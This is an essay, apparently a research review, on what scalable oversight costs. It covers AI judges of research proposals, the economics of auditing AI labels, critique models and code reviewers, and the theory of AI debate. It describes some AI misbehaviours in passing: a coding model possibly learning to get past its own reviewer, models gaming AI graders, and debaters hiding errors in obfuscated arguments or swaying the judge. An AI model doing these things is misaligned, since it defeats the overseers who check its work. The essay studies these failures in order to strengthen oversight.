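*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose between proposals for AI safety research as experienced researchers would. This task is closer to the work that scalable oversight is meant for than comparing two summaries of a Reddit post, which any careful reader can do. Even specialists find research plans hard to judge, and nobody can quickly check the answer.

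Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 prompts, each describing a research problem. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each prompt. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart while reporting strong confidence. After limiting how often any proposal could appear, they had 92 pairs. Other researchers who had not taken part in that researcher's discussions favored the same proposal 77% of the time.

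The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The other models' scores were all consistent with guessing, including those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the benchmark can't rank the models precisely.

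Part of the shortfall comes from a consistent bias. The models had the same instructions as the researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but they often judged by that anyway, especially when both proposals answered the same prompt. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. Its overall score implies that it got only about four of the 18 same-prompt pairs right, far worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues hid the prompt, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

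The researchers noticed this bias because they had human verdicts to compare with the models' grades. A lab using the same models as graders without such verdicts would have rewarded proposals for echoing the question.

The low scores should be interpreted cautiously. The benchmark measures agreement with ten researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have worked. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched one another's only 53% of the time. Some disagreements arose because one person had misread the proposal, but others reflected different expectations about which techniques would work or different views of what mattered. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had the resources to form a considered opinion, since the researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal and Fable 5 wrote few tokens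 and could not search the web. More reasoning did help Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

Weak judgment of research proposals also matters less when an agent can try many ideas and easily score the results by experiment. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks measure. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But this approach depends on the benchmark measuring the right thing, and many questions about future AI systems have no benchmark.

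### The price of a correct label

Dividing the price of a label by the judge's accuracy gives a cost per correct label, but this measure undervalues accuracy. Suppose an AI judge compares two proposals in both orders, at 28 cents each, for a total of 56 cents. Each correct label costs 62 cents if the judge is right 90% of the time and 93 cents if it is right 60% of the time. By this measure, the more accurate judge saves only 31 cents per correct label, and a coin toss is better than either because it is free and right half the time.

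The calculation goes wrong because the lab doesn't know which labels are correct, and finding out takes human time. In TASTE's schedule, each researcher spent about 30 minutes on a prompt, including discussion. With four researchers on each of 45 prompts, that makes 90 hours for 92 usable labels, or about an hour per label. (Dropping the limit on repeated proposals would have given 166 labels, but less varied ones.) At an illustrative $100 an hour, an expert label costs about $100, nearly 180 times the price of the AI judgment.

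Now suppose the lab wants 95% of its labels to be correct. Experts recheck a random share of the AI labels and replace the wrong ones, and for the moment their verdicts are always right. If the judge's accuracy is *p* and experts recheck a share *f*, then the final accuracy is *p* + *f*(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 0.95 gives the share they must recheck:

*f* = (0.95 − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

| | AI judge right 90% of the time | AI judge right 60% of the time |
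| --- | --- | --- |
| AI judgment, per label | $0.56 | $0.56 |
| Share of labels that experts recheck | 50% | 87.5% |
| Expert time, per label | $50.00 | $87.50 |
| Total, per label | $50.56 | $88.06 |
| Total, per correct label | $53.22 | $92.69 |

Experts working alone would cost $100 per label, so the weaker judge saves little. In both cases the AI judgment makes up about 1% of the total cost or less, so even a free judge would barely reduce it. Raising the judge's accuracy from 60% to 90%, however, saves $37.50 of expert time per label, so the lab could pay 60 times as much for the AI judgment and still spend less overall.

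The lab saves that money only if it would otherwise pay for the expert review. A lab that trains on unchecked labels pays only 56 cents, so a more accurate judge at $5 would cost it about nine times as much. Cheap AI feedback can therefore strengthen the cost objection in practice, because it lowers the price that other schemes have to compete with.

### Cheaper ways to audit

Experts can catch more mistakes by rechecking the labels a judge is least confident in than by rechecking labels at random. If half of a 90%-accurate judge's mistakes fell among its least confident 10% of labels, experts could recheck only those and still reach 95% accuracy, for about $10.56 per label. *IDEAlign* recommends this triage. It requires a judge whose confidence reliably indicates its accuracy, and it misses confident mistakes.

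Another option is to ask the judge repeatedly and take a majority vote, but a judge's mistakes are not independent, so more votes from a biased judge mostly repeat the bias. If mistakes were independent, five votes from a judge that is right 78% of the time would give a correct majority about 93% of the time. A judge that is right 60% of the time would need about 40 votes to reach 90%, which would still cost only about $22. When Lee and colleagues averaged 16 samples of their labeller's reasoning, agreement with people fell from 78% to between 73% and 76%.

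A lab could also use experts to measure the judge's accuracy instead of correcting its labels one at a time. To estimate accuracy to within five percentage points, it needs about 140 expert verdicts for a judge that is right 90% of the time and about 370 for one that is right 60% of the time. At $100 per verdict, the larger audit costs $37,000, or 37 cents per label if spread over 100,000 labels, which is less than the AI judgment itself costs. The experts could also look for patterns in the mistakes, such as the preference for proposals that echo the prompt, so that the lab could fix the instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2026)*, a statistical review with the same main title as Lambert's book, treats an AI label as a biased stand-in for a human one. It describes work on combining many AI labels with a few good human ones, with guarantees that the combination recovers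 human preferences under certain conditions.

The best argument that cheap AI feedback removes the cost objection is that a lab doesn't need people to check most of the labels. Training can absorb random errors, and a few hundred expert verdicts can expose many of the systematic ones. The lab would have to repeat this expert audit as the model changes and learns new ways to get high scores from the AI judge, but even monthly audits at $37,000 would be affordable for a frontier lab.

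The case depends on the experts being right. If the 77% agreement in TASTE roughly measures their accuracy, rechecking every label from the 60% judge would raise accuracy only to 77%, and no audit budget would reach 95%. Rechecking half the labels from a 90%-accurate judge would lower accuracy to 83.5%, because the experts would overrule correct labels more often than they fixed wrong ones. The lab would also struggle to discover that the judge was 90% accurate, since an audit would count many of its correct answers as mistakes.

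At that point the obstacle is the limit on what people can verify, and cheaper AI feedback doesn't raise that limit. A lab could rely on a stronger AI judge and stop auditing it, but Bai and colleagues warn that this kind of supervision works only if the supervisor keeps up with the model's capabilities and "remains aligned with our intended goals". *Quick thoughts* calls the resulting problem circular, because the argument that the new system is safe depends on the assistant that supervised it being safe. The solution is to make the human verdicts more accurate, for instance by giving the experts a model that points out flaws they would have missed.

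## Critique models

A *critique model* reads a piece of work and lists what is wrong with it, so a person can check specific complaints instead of searching for faults. In Constitutional AI, the model used its critiques to revise its own answers. OpenAI developed critique models to help people judge answers, starting with summaries in 2022. By October 2025, it had a product that reviewed more than 100,000 code changes a day.

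### From summaries to planted bugs

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI researchers trained models to imitate human critiques of short summaries. They asked labelers to list every flaw they could find in a summary, alone or with up to eight model-written critiques. Labelers with the critiques found about 50% more flaws.

Some of those extra flaws might have been invalid critiques that labelers accepted because a model had suggested them, so the researchers also used summaries whose writers had deliberately hidden a flaw. Labelers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The writers judged 71% of the critiques from assisted labelers to be valid, and 73% of those from unassisted labelers. The help therefore let labelers find more flaws without making their critiques much less reliable, but it didn't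 save them any time.

OpenAI applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a model described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024). Critics are hard to train because the person who scores their critiques may not know what is wrong with the code either. The researchers solved this by paying contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. Each contractor then ranked several critiques of the code they had altered, already knowing what a good critique should mention. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the critic with reinforcement learning.

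Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% on bugs ChatGPT produced by itself. The human critics, experienced contractors from the group that produced ChatGPT's training data, took a median of about 50 minutes per critique.

CriticGPT also invented problems, less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people. McAleese and colleagues call the rate "still quite high". Longer critiques were more likely to mention the real bug but also more likely to include a false one. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and using a formula to choose one, with a bonus for each problem raised.

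Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques covered the serious problems about as well as CriticGPT alone and included fewer invented problems. They mostly deleted invented problems, and less often added something the model had missed. Reviewers preferred these joint critiques to unaided human ones 60% of the time.

The researchers did not test whether better critiques led to a better model because they considered it prohibitively expensive to collect a separate set of training data for each balance between real and invented bugs in the critiques. OpenAI announced in *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that it was starting to bring models like CriticGPT into its human raters' work. This puts CriticGPT at the middle adoption level, since people would still supply the scores.

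### Why OpenAI accepted missed bugs

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's later code reviewer in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. Developers usually submit code as a *pull request*, a proposed change that someone reviews before it joins the main project. CriticGPT saw only short pieces of code, but the newer reviewer can search the whole project and run the code. In tests with GPT-5, this access helped it catch more critical bugs and raise fewer false alarms.

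A reviewer's *recall* is the share of real bugs it catches, and its *precision* is the share of its comments that are correct. OpenAI gave up some recall for higher precision. Trębacz and colleagues judge a comment by its expected value to the developer:

*p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F*

The comment is worth posting if *p* is greater than (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*), where *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* is the cost saved by catching the bug, *V* is the cost of checking the comment, and *F* is the damage from a false alarm.

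Suppose a false alarm wastes five minutes on top of the time spent checking it. The reviewer then needs to be this confident before it comments:

| Time saved if the bug is real | Comment takes 10 minutes to check | Comment takes an hour to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 75% | Never worth posting |
| 2 hours | 12% | 52% |
| 40 hours | 0.6% | 2.7% |

Checking a comment can realistically take an hour. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz recalled several comments that seemed wrong until an hour's investigation showed they were right. The formula tends to remove comments like these unless the stakes are high. Scalable oversight is most needed for problems that people find hard to check, so a reviewer designed for convenience may leave out some of the most important problems.

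Judging by the bottom row, a warning that is almost certainly false still seems worth posting if the bug would be serious enough. But a developer who received dozens of false warnings for each real one would soon stop reading them, so the harm from a false alarm includes the later comments that the developer ignores. Suppose 100 serious bugs reach review. A sensitive reviewer flags 80 of them but raises so many false alarms that developers read only half of its comments and learn of 40 bugs. A more selective reviewer flags only 60, but developers read 90% of its comments and learn of 54.

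Trębacz and colleagues argue that defenses often fail because they are so impractical that people choose not to use them, which is why OpenAI accepted missed bugs. They report the same problem with permission prompts in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), where frequent requests for approval drove users to a mode with no enforced limits.

Computation was a smaller obstacle. The reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed, using a small fraction of the tokens it took to write the code. Extra computation mostly reduced false alarms, so a lab can use more compute to save developers' attention.

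### What the usage figures measure

The reviewer checks every pull request inside OpenAI, as well as the 100,000 outside pull requests a day. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and over 80% of the reactions developers left were positive.

Those are good figures for an automated reviewer. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) examined AI review tools on GitHub and found that developers acted on between 0.9% and 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool, compared with 60% of valid human comments. The comparison with OpenAI is loose because the projects differ and because OpenAI's developers often have its coding agent, Codex, make the fix, which makes it easier to act on a comment.

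*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found weaker results for other tools. Projects accepted 45% of the pull requests on which only automated reviewers had commented, compared with 68% of those on which only people had. Poor comments may have contributed, but maintainers may also have spent less time on changes they didn't want. The researchers also searched the comments on 98 rejected pull requests for keywords about serious problems, such as crashes or security holes. For 12 of the 13 automated reviewers, comments with these keywords made up less than 60% of the total on average. The sample is small, and a keyword search can miss useful comments.

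*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that a developer can apply a suggestion or close a discussion without fixing the underlying problem, so neither action is proof of a repair.

Acceptance rates also can't measure the bugs that a reviewer missed, which OpenAI accepted as a tradeoff. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer accepted changes needed a later bug fix. This is better evidence because it concerns what happened after review, but it counts only bugs that somebody eventually noticed.

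### Paying to save attention

In March 2026 Anthropic released a code reviewer that it already ran on nearly all of its own pull requests. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a team of agents that search for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings to remove false alarms, and rank the remaining bugs. A review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15–25. An engineer paid $100 an hour earns $20 in 12 minutes.

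Anthropic had a strong reason to pay for the new system because its engineers were producing three times as much code as a year earlier, and reviewers were skimming much of it. With the system, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. A person still has to approve each change. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the system's findings as incorrect, but false alarms are probably more common than that, since an engineer can ignore a bad comment without marking it.

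OpenAI faced similar pressure, as its weekly pull requests more than doubled between late 2025 and July 2026. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes letting developers give the reviewer rules for their own project, such as never renaming a field that another service depends on. With the rules, the reviewer found 98% of the project-specific problems it was required to find in OpenAI's tests, compared with 58.3% without them. But broad rules produced noise, so someone has to write narrow ones and keep them current.

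These labs adopted costly oversight although no safety regulation required it. They were already paying for code review, and otherwise engineers' work would have had to wait or go unread. The oversight partly replaced a larger expense, whereas the sceptical argument treats it as an added cost.

Replacing human reviewers with models can go too far. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built a product with about a million lines of code without writing any by hand. Agents do almost all of the review of its pull requests, and human review is optional. The team lets changes through with few checks because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Its engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until they gave much of that work to agents too.

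*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift at a mid-sized software company that aimed to double accepted pull requests per engineer. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%.

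People seem to have done more careful review in total, even though the percentages fell. If the percentages cover the same period as the growth in volume, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, so quality didn't suddenly collapse. But He and colleagues note that many defects don't lead to reversals, and that the reversal rate is a weak measure of how hard the code will be to maintain. In public AI research projects, Bodkin and colleagues found even less human review among developers who run many agents at once. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these developers' pull requests, compared with about half for the same kind of developer in early 2024.

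A critique model can make people feel safe checking less work, even though it is meant to help them check more. Trębacz has seen colleagues treat a clean review as proof that code is safe. Not all developers do this. In the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers reported checking whether AI comments were valid. But checking the comments only catches false alarms, not bugs that the AI didn't mention.

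### A review tool or a training signal?

OpenAI's public reviewer is a tool for people, so it belongs at the middle adoption level. OpenAI also uses automated checks as a reward when training models to write code, but Trębacz and colleagues explain that these checks need a different design from the public reviewer's.

A grader used in training can raise false alarms without annoying users, so OpenAI lets it be oversensitive to catch as many mistakes as possible. It can also be given extra information about the task, while a model reviewing real code has to infer what the developer wanted. Trębacz and colleagues worry that a single model used for both jobs would do both badly. For example, a coding model trained to score well with an oversensitive grader might learn to write overly cautious code.

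OpenAI's production training includes automated verification of code, which is AI feedback if a model does the checking. But OpenAI doesn't disclose whether these checks write critiques or only give scores, so we can't tell whether critiques supply the reward. Code review and training could still become more closely linked. OpenAI monitors how well the reviewer grades Codex's output, and Trębacz sees developers' responses to the reviewer's comments as a possible training signal. Using that signal without correction would teach the reviewer to find the bugs that developers readily recognize.

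The reviewer and the coding agent are also the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. The same product often does both jobs elsewhere. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) identified 248,641 pull requests that an AI agent wrote and an AI reviewed. In about 82% of them, all the AI reviews came from the same product that wrote the pull request.

OpenAI looks for signs that Codex is learning to get past its own reviewer. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on Codex's code and human code. These figures are reassuring about the problems the reviewer raises, but they would not reflect a bug that Codex can't recognize as either writer or reviewer.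 In a separate test with less computation, the reviewer's recall fell faster on Codex's code than on human code.

### Work that people cannot check

Code is unusually easy to oversee because people can run it, test it and trace failures to their causes. An engineer who doubts a reviewer's comment can usually find out whether it's right, given enough time. OpenAI's reviewer therefore helps mainly with the problem of volume that Shlegeris describes. Its success is weak evidence that similar tools would help with research plans or other work that experts can't reliably judge even after long study.

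McAleese and colleagues came closer to that harder case in an experiment that gave contractors two solutions to a difficult programming problem, only one of which passed its tests. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. CriticGPT-style critiques did not help them significantly. The researchers suspected that the critic had too little computation, since ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution while the critic had only one attempt at each critique. More computation might fix this, but it would make the critic more expensive on the hardest problems.

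Saunders and colleagues also found that their models could sometimes tell that an answer was flawed without being able to explain the flaw to a person, and they saw no clear sign that this gap shrank in larger models. Better critic training might help, but training on planted flaws works only if the person planting them understands the work well enough to know that they are flaws.

A critique is of little use to someone who can't tell whether it is true, even if it is well explained. An engineer who doubts a critic's comment can spend an hour in the code and find the answer, but someone judging a research plan may have nothing comparable to consult. They would need another way to test the critic's claim, such as hearing a second model argue against it.

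## Debate in theory: what debaters and judges must spend

Debate provides that second model. If one AI debater claims that a research plan has a flaw, the other can defend the plan, and the two argue until their disagreement narrows to a point small enough for the judge to check.

Theorists study how much work debate requires of the judge and of the honest debater, who argues for the correct answer. In the original 2018 version, the judge does very little, but the honest debater may need an impossible amount of computation. Later versions reduce the debater's work, but each handles only certain kinds of argument.

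### A weak judge and unlimited debaters

Suppose a judge wants to know how many prime numbers are below 2²⁰⁰. One debater, Alice, gives a total for the whole range and for each half of it, and the judge checks that the halves add up. If the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too, and the other debater, Bob, points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 200 splits a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done 200 additions and one test, instead of testing about 10⁶⁰ numbers.

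Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One such problem is working out perfect play in a board game with a limited number of moves. The judge needs only an amount of time that also grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. With the same time limit, a judge who just checked solutions proposed by one AI could settle only the problems in a class called NP, which most researchers believe is much smaller.

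The PSPACE result assumes perfect play, which can require an infeasible amount of computation. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes would take about 10³⁰ steps to produce Alice's first total. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need more than 30,000 years. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect real models to achieve it.

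The judge can need to read very little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits. Suppose a circuit of *s* simple logic gates can compute the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, Bob names one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that gate. The judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion. (The paper's headline figure of about 20 bits for a million-bit question leaves out a multiplier that depends on the problem.) But Alice still has to write out a trillion values for the trillion-gate circuit, and the general result again assumes debaters with unlimited computation.

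### Limiting the honest debater's work

A lab can't train debaters that need 40,000 years per question. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, therefore designed a version that limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. It applies to tasks that a person could check step by step, given enough time:

1. Alice carries out the whole task and writes down every step. Where a step depends on human judgment, Alice predicts what a person would say.
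2. Bob either accepts the result or points to one step as wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking a person if it depends on human judgment.

One of the paper's examples is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The review should exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. Suppose Alice screens 10,000 studies, and a person would need half an hour to assess each one. Checking all of Alice's decisions would take 5,000 hours. In the debate, Bob disputes Alice's decision to exclude one study, and a person spends half an hour assessing that study. If Alice was right to exclude it, Alice wins.

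If the task takes *T* steps, the honest debater's computation grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, only slightly faster than the task itself. The number of human judgments per debate stays constant however long the task is. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computation, because a correct transcript has no wrong step for the opponent to find, and an honest debater checking an incorrect transcript can always find one.

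People often disagree about whether a study is flawed, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version for uncertain judgments. Alice states the probability that a rater would call the study flawed, say 75%, and if Bob objects, the judge polls raters. In this version, the number of human judgments and the honest debater's computation both grow with *K*², where *K* measures how much a small shift in people's judgments can change the final answer.

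This version has very large constants. Even when *K* is 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million ratings to settle one dispute, because it tests Alice's probability to within about 0.17 percentage points. Testing it to within ten points would take about 100 ratings. The large number is convenient for the proof, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. A lab would surely accept a coarser test, but the published guarantee wouldn't cover that test.

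Having to write out every step may be a more serious problem. A model can learn shortcuts that people can't follow, and a version of the same reasoning that people can check may be far longer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the same research, considers a case where the checkable version is as long as the model's entire pre-training dataset, which would make the guarantee "useless in practice".

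The theorem also assumes that debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, and it covers only the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can win honestly while choosing arguments that also influence the judge on some other matter.

The two proposals also differ in what they cost after training. Under Irving and colleagues' proposal, a lab could stop running debates once the model is trained and use its answers directly. In doubly-efficient debate, the lab must also pay to run a second model, Bob, which keeps checking Alice's work without human help. Users rely on an answer only if Bob raises no objection.

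### Obfuscated arguments

Alice could summarize her argument and expand only the part that Bob disputes, rather than write everything out. If the argument has 100 parts, each with 100 smaller parts of 100 steps each, she would write 300 items instead of a million.

When Alice splits a claim into parts and Bob picks one to dispute, the debate works only if Bob can tell which part is wrong. Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that it isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a feasible time. With almost no effort, Alice can falsely claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges and say that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that this is false but can't tell which range to dispute. If the debate runs for six rounds and only one of the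 ten ranges hides the error in each, Bob has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing right every time.

Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, note that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments, so the problem isn't confined to number theory. A judge can't rule against Alice whenever her argument is long and Bob claims it hides an error, because a dishonest Bob could claim the same about a correct argument.

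### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution, first released in 2025, is to stop requiring Bob to find the error. Alice becomes the *prover* and Bob the *estimator*, who only has to say how likely each claim is:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into subclaims.
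3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. The protocol compares these with Bob's earlier probability. Alice gains if the earlier one was off in the direction Alice named, and loses if it was off in the other direction.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the protocol compares Bob's probability with that verdict.

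Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain is zero, so obfuscation no longer gives her an advantage. If Alice is honest and knows which claims are true, she can still gain whenever Bob's probabilities are wrong.

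The theorem guarantees that some honest Bob can keep Alice's gains from lying close to zero with a "comparable" amount of computation, but "comparable" can mean a large multiple. The upper limit on Bob's computation includes the factor *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 128 for two subclaims, about 164,000 for five and over 10 billion for ten. A trained Bob might need far less computation than this limit, but the proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs Bob using the true answers, which no lab would have for the questions that matter, so training would have to find such a Bob some other way.

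### Stable arguments

For an honest Alice to be sure of winning, the argument must also be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then:

probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. If two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to change the majority, so ρ is 4. If 50 of 99 studies favor the drug, a single bad study changes the majority, so ρ is 50. In a mathematical proof that needs every step, ρ equals the number of steps. The 2025 version defined stability differently, which caused an error in the main theorem. The 2026 revision corrects this error.

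An honest Alice can lose with a correct but unstable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one. This could limit the capability of a lab's models as well as raise its costs, since training wouldn't reward correct answers that have only unstable arguments behind them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters prove mathematical subclaims in a language that a computer can check, and using debate for the rest. Researchers don't yet know how many important questions have stable arguments.

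Stability also affects the number of debates a lab has to run. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too unstable. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. If Alice is lying, each pick has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on another lie, so a debate with *d* rounds exposes Alice with probability at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*.

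Three rounds with 99 subclaims each produce 970,299 claims at the bottom level. If ρ is 4, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching the lie, and 293 debates are enough for a 99% chance. If ρ is 50, reaching the same chance takes about 576,000 debates, and most of the saving disappears.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it learns about human judgment only by asking for verdicts. Any such protocol must consult people, or the debaters' predictions of them, a number of times that grows at least as fast as ρ*ᵈ*. Cleverer rules alone won't remove this requirement, so researchers would need to find a pattern in human judgment that a protocol could exploit.

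If arguments have to be stable anyway, a second debater may be unnecessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful. They show that a single AI can prove its result to a judge who spot-checks a few human judgments, provided that the result would still hold if a small share of all the judgments were wrong. If it would hold with 1% of them wrong, the judge needs on the order of 100 checks. But this method requires a precise specification of the whole computation in advance, which a research plan rarely has.

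### Can training find the honest strategy?

A good strategy is of no use to a lab if training doesn't find it. Irving and colleagues describe how training might cycle. Both debaters learn to be honest and, without lies to practice on, forget how to expose them. A debater that starts lying again then wins. A lab could keep older versions as opponents, at some extra cost, but this doesn't always work.

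*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) offers efficient methods for reaching an equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing strategy, even when there are too many possible arguments to list. The methods rely on a procedure that searches for strong replies, and the paper assumes that the equilibrium answer is correct.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know how the judge decides and must learn it from verdicts, one question at a time, without ever seeing the correct answers. The paper counts the wrong answers they give before they learn. It defines a number *d*, the *debate learning dimension*, that equals the smallest limit on this count that any fixed strategy can guarantee when the debaters cooperate. If *d* is infinite, no such strategy can guarantee a finite number of mistakes.

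Competing debaters can do much worse. In one constructed example, Bob has no strategy that guarantees a win in even one round, so by a standard measure all his strategies are equally good, including one that never makes a useful objection. A quarter of the time, Alice starts with a wrong answer and repeats it forever, winning every debate because Bob never successfully challenges it. A lab that watched only Alice's win rate would think training had succeeded. A better training objective for Bob fixes the problem in this example. In another example, competing debaters can still be wrong half the time with the better objective, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. These examples show that competition can fail, but not how often it would fail for language models.

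A judge's mistakes in debate also do more damage than wrong labels do in ordinary training. A learner trained on labels need not make many more mistakes in the long run than there are wrong labels. In debate, *k* wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *d*. If *d* is 10, 100 wrong verdicts could lead to about 1,000 wrong answers. This is a worst case, but the specialists in *TASTE* matched each other's confident preferences only 77% of the time, so a lab should expect many wrong verdicts on research plans. It might have to spend more on each verdict than on an ordinary label.

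### From growth rates to a bill

The theorems answer one version of the cost objection by showing that an honest debater need not do vastly more work than a dishonest one when the argument is stable or short enough to write out. They describe how the work grows as questions get harder, but not what it would cost, because they leave out or exaggerate the constants that a lab would multiply by its number of rollouts.

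The requirement of "a constant number of human judgments" applies to each debate, so the total grows with the number of debates. Even one 30-second verdict on each of Beam's 100 million rollouts would take people about 417 working years. Irving and colleagues expected this problem and proposed leaving most verdicts to a reward model. They argue that this model could be weaker than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. But the reward model's errors would then be judge errors, which Lechner and colleagues found can be very damaging.

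The debaters' computation is just as hard to price. At the $50 per million output tokens that Willison lists for GPT-6 Astra, a 10,000-token answer costs 50 cents. Alice's transcript, the version that people can check, costs $50 if it is 100 times as long as the answer and $1 if it is twice as long, and Bob also has to read it. No theorem establishes which multiple is closer to the truth for a code change or a research plan, or how many debates it takes before the debaters play well enough for the guarantees to apply. A lab can learn this only by training debaters and measuring the results.

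## Debate in training: measured cost and benefit

Most experiments on debate have measured how often a judge picks the right answer after hearing both sides. A lab would also need to know whether training a model to win debates makes it better at its work, and how much that costs compared with training against a single AI judge. Researchers had little direct evidence on either question before 2026.

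### Early experiments with judges

Researchers first tested debate on reading comprehension, where it is easy to give the debaters an advantage over the judge. Both debaters can read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, but the judge sees only the passages they quote. One debater argues for the right answer to a question about the story and the other for a wrong answer. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge talks to a single adviser who argues for a wrong answer half the time.

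In 2023 Michael, Mahdi, Rein and colleagues ran this test with people in every role, including much of New York University's debate team. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, reports that judges eventually reached about 84% accuracy with debate, roughly ten percentage points better than with consultancy. They still confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions, even though the students had come in for several hours a week for several months. Debates were 68% as long as consultancies, because a judge with only one adviser had to ask more questions. Bowman measures this difference in words, not judging time. Reading a whole story takes 20 to 45 minutes, so a debate saves the judge time only if it takes less than that.

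Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the students with language models, and human judges again did better with debate. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on results up to late 2024, reports that an AI judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate under consultancy. However, the AI judge believed its lone adviser about 90% of the time, so consultancy was easy to beat.

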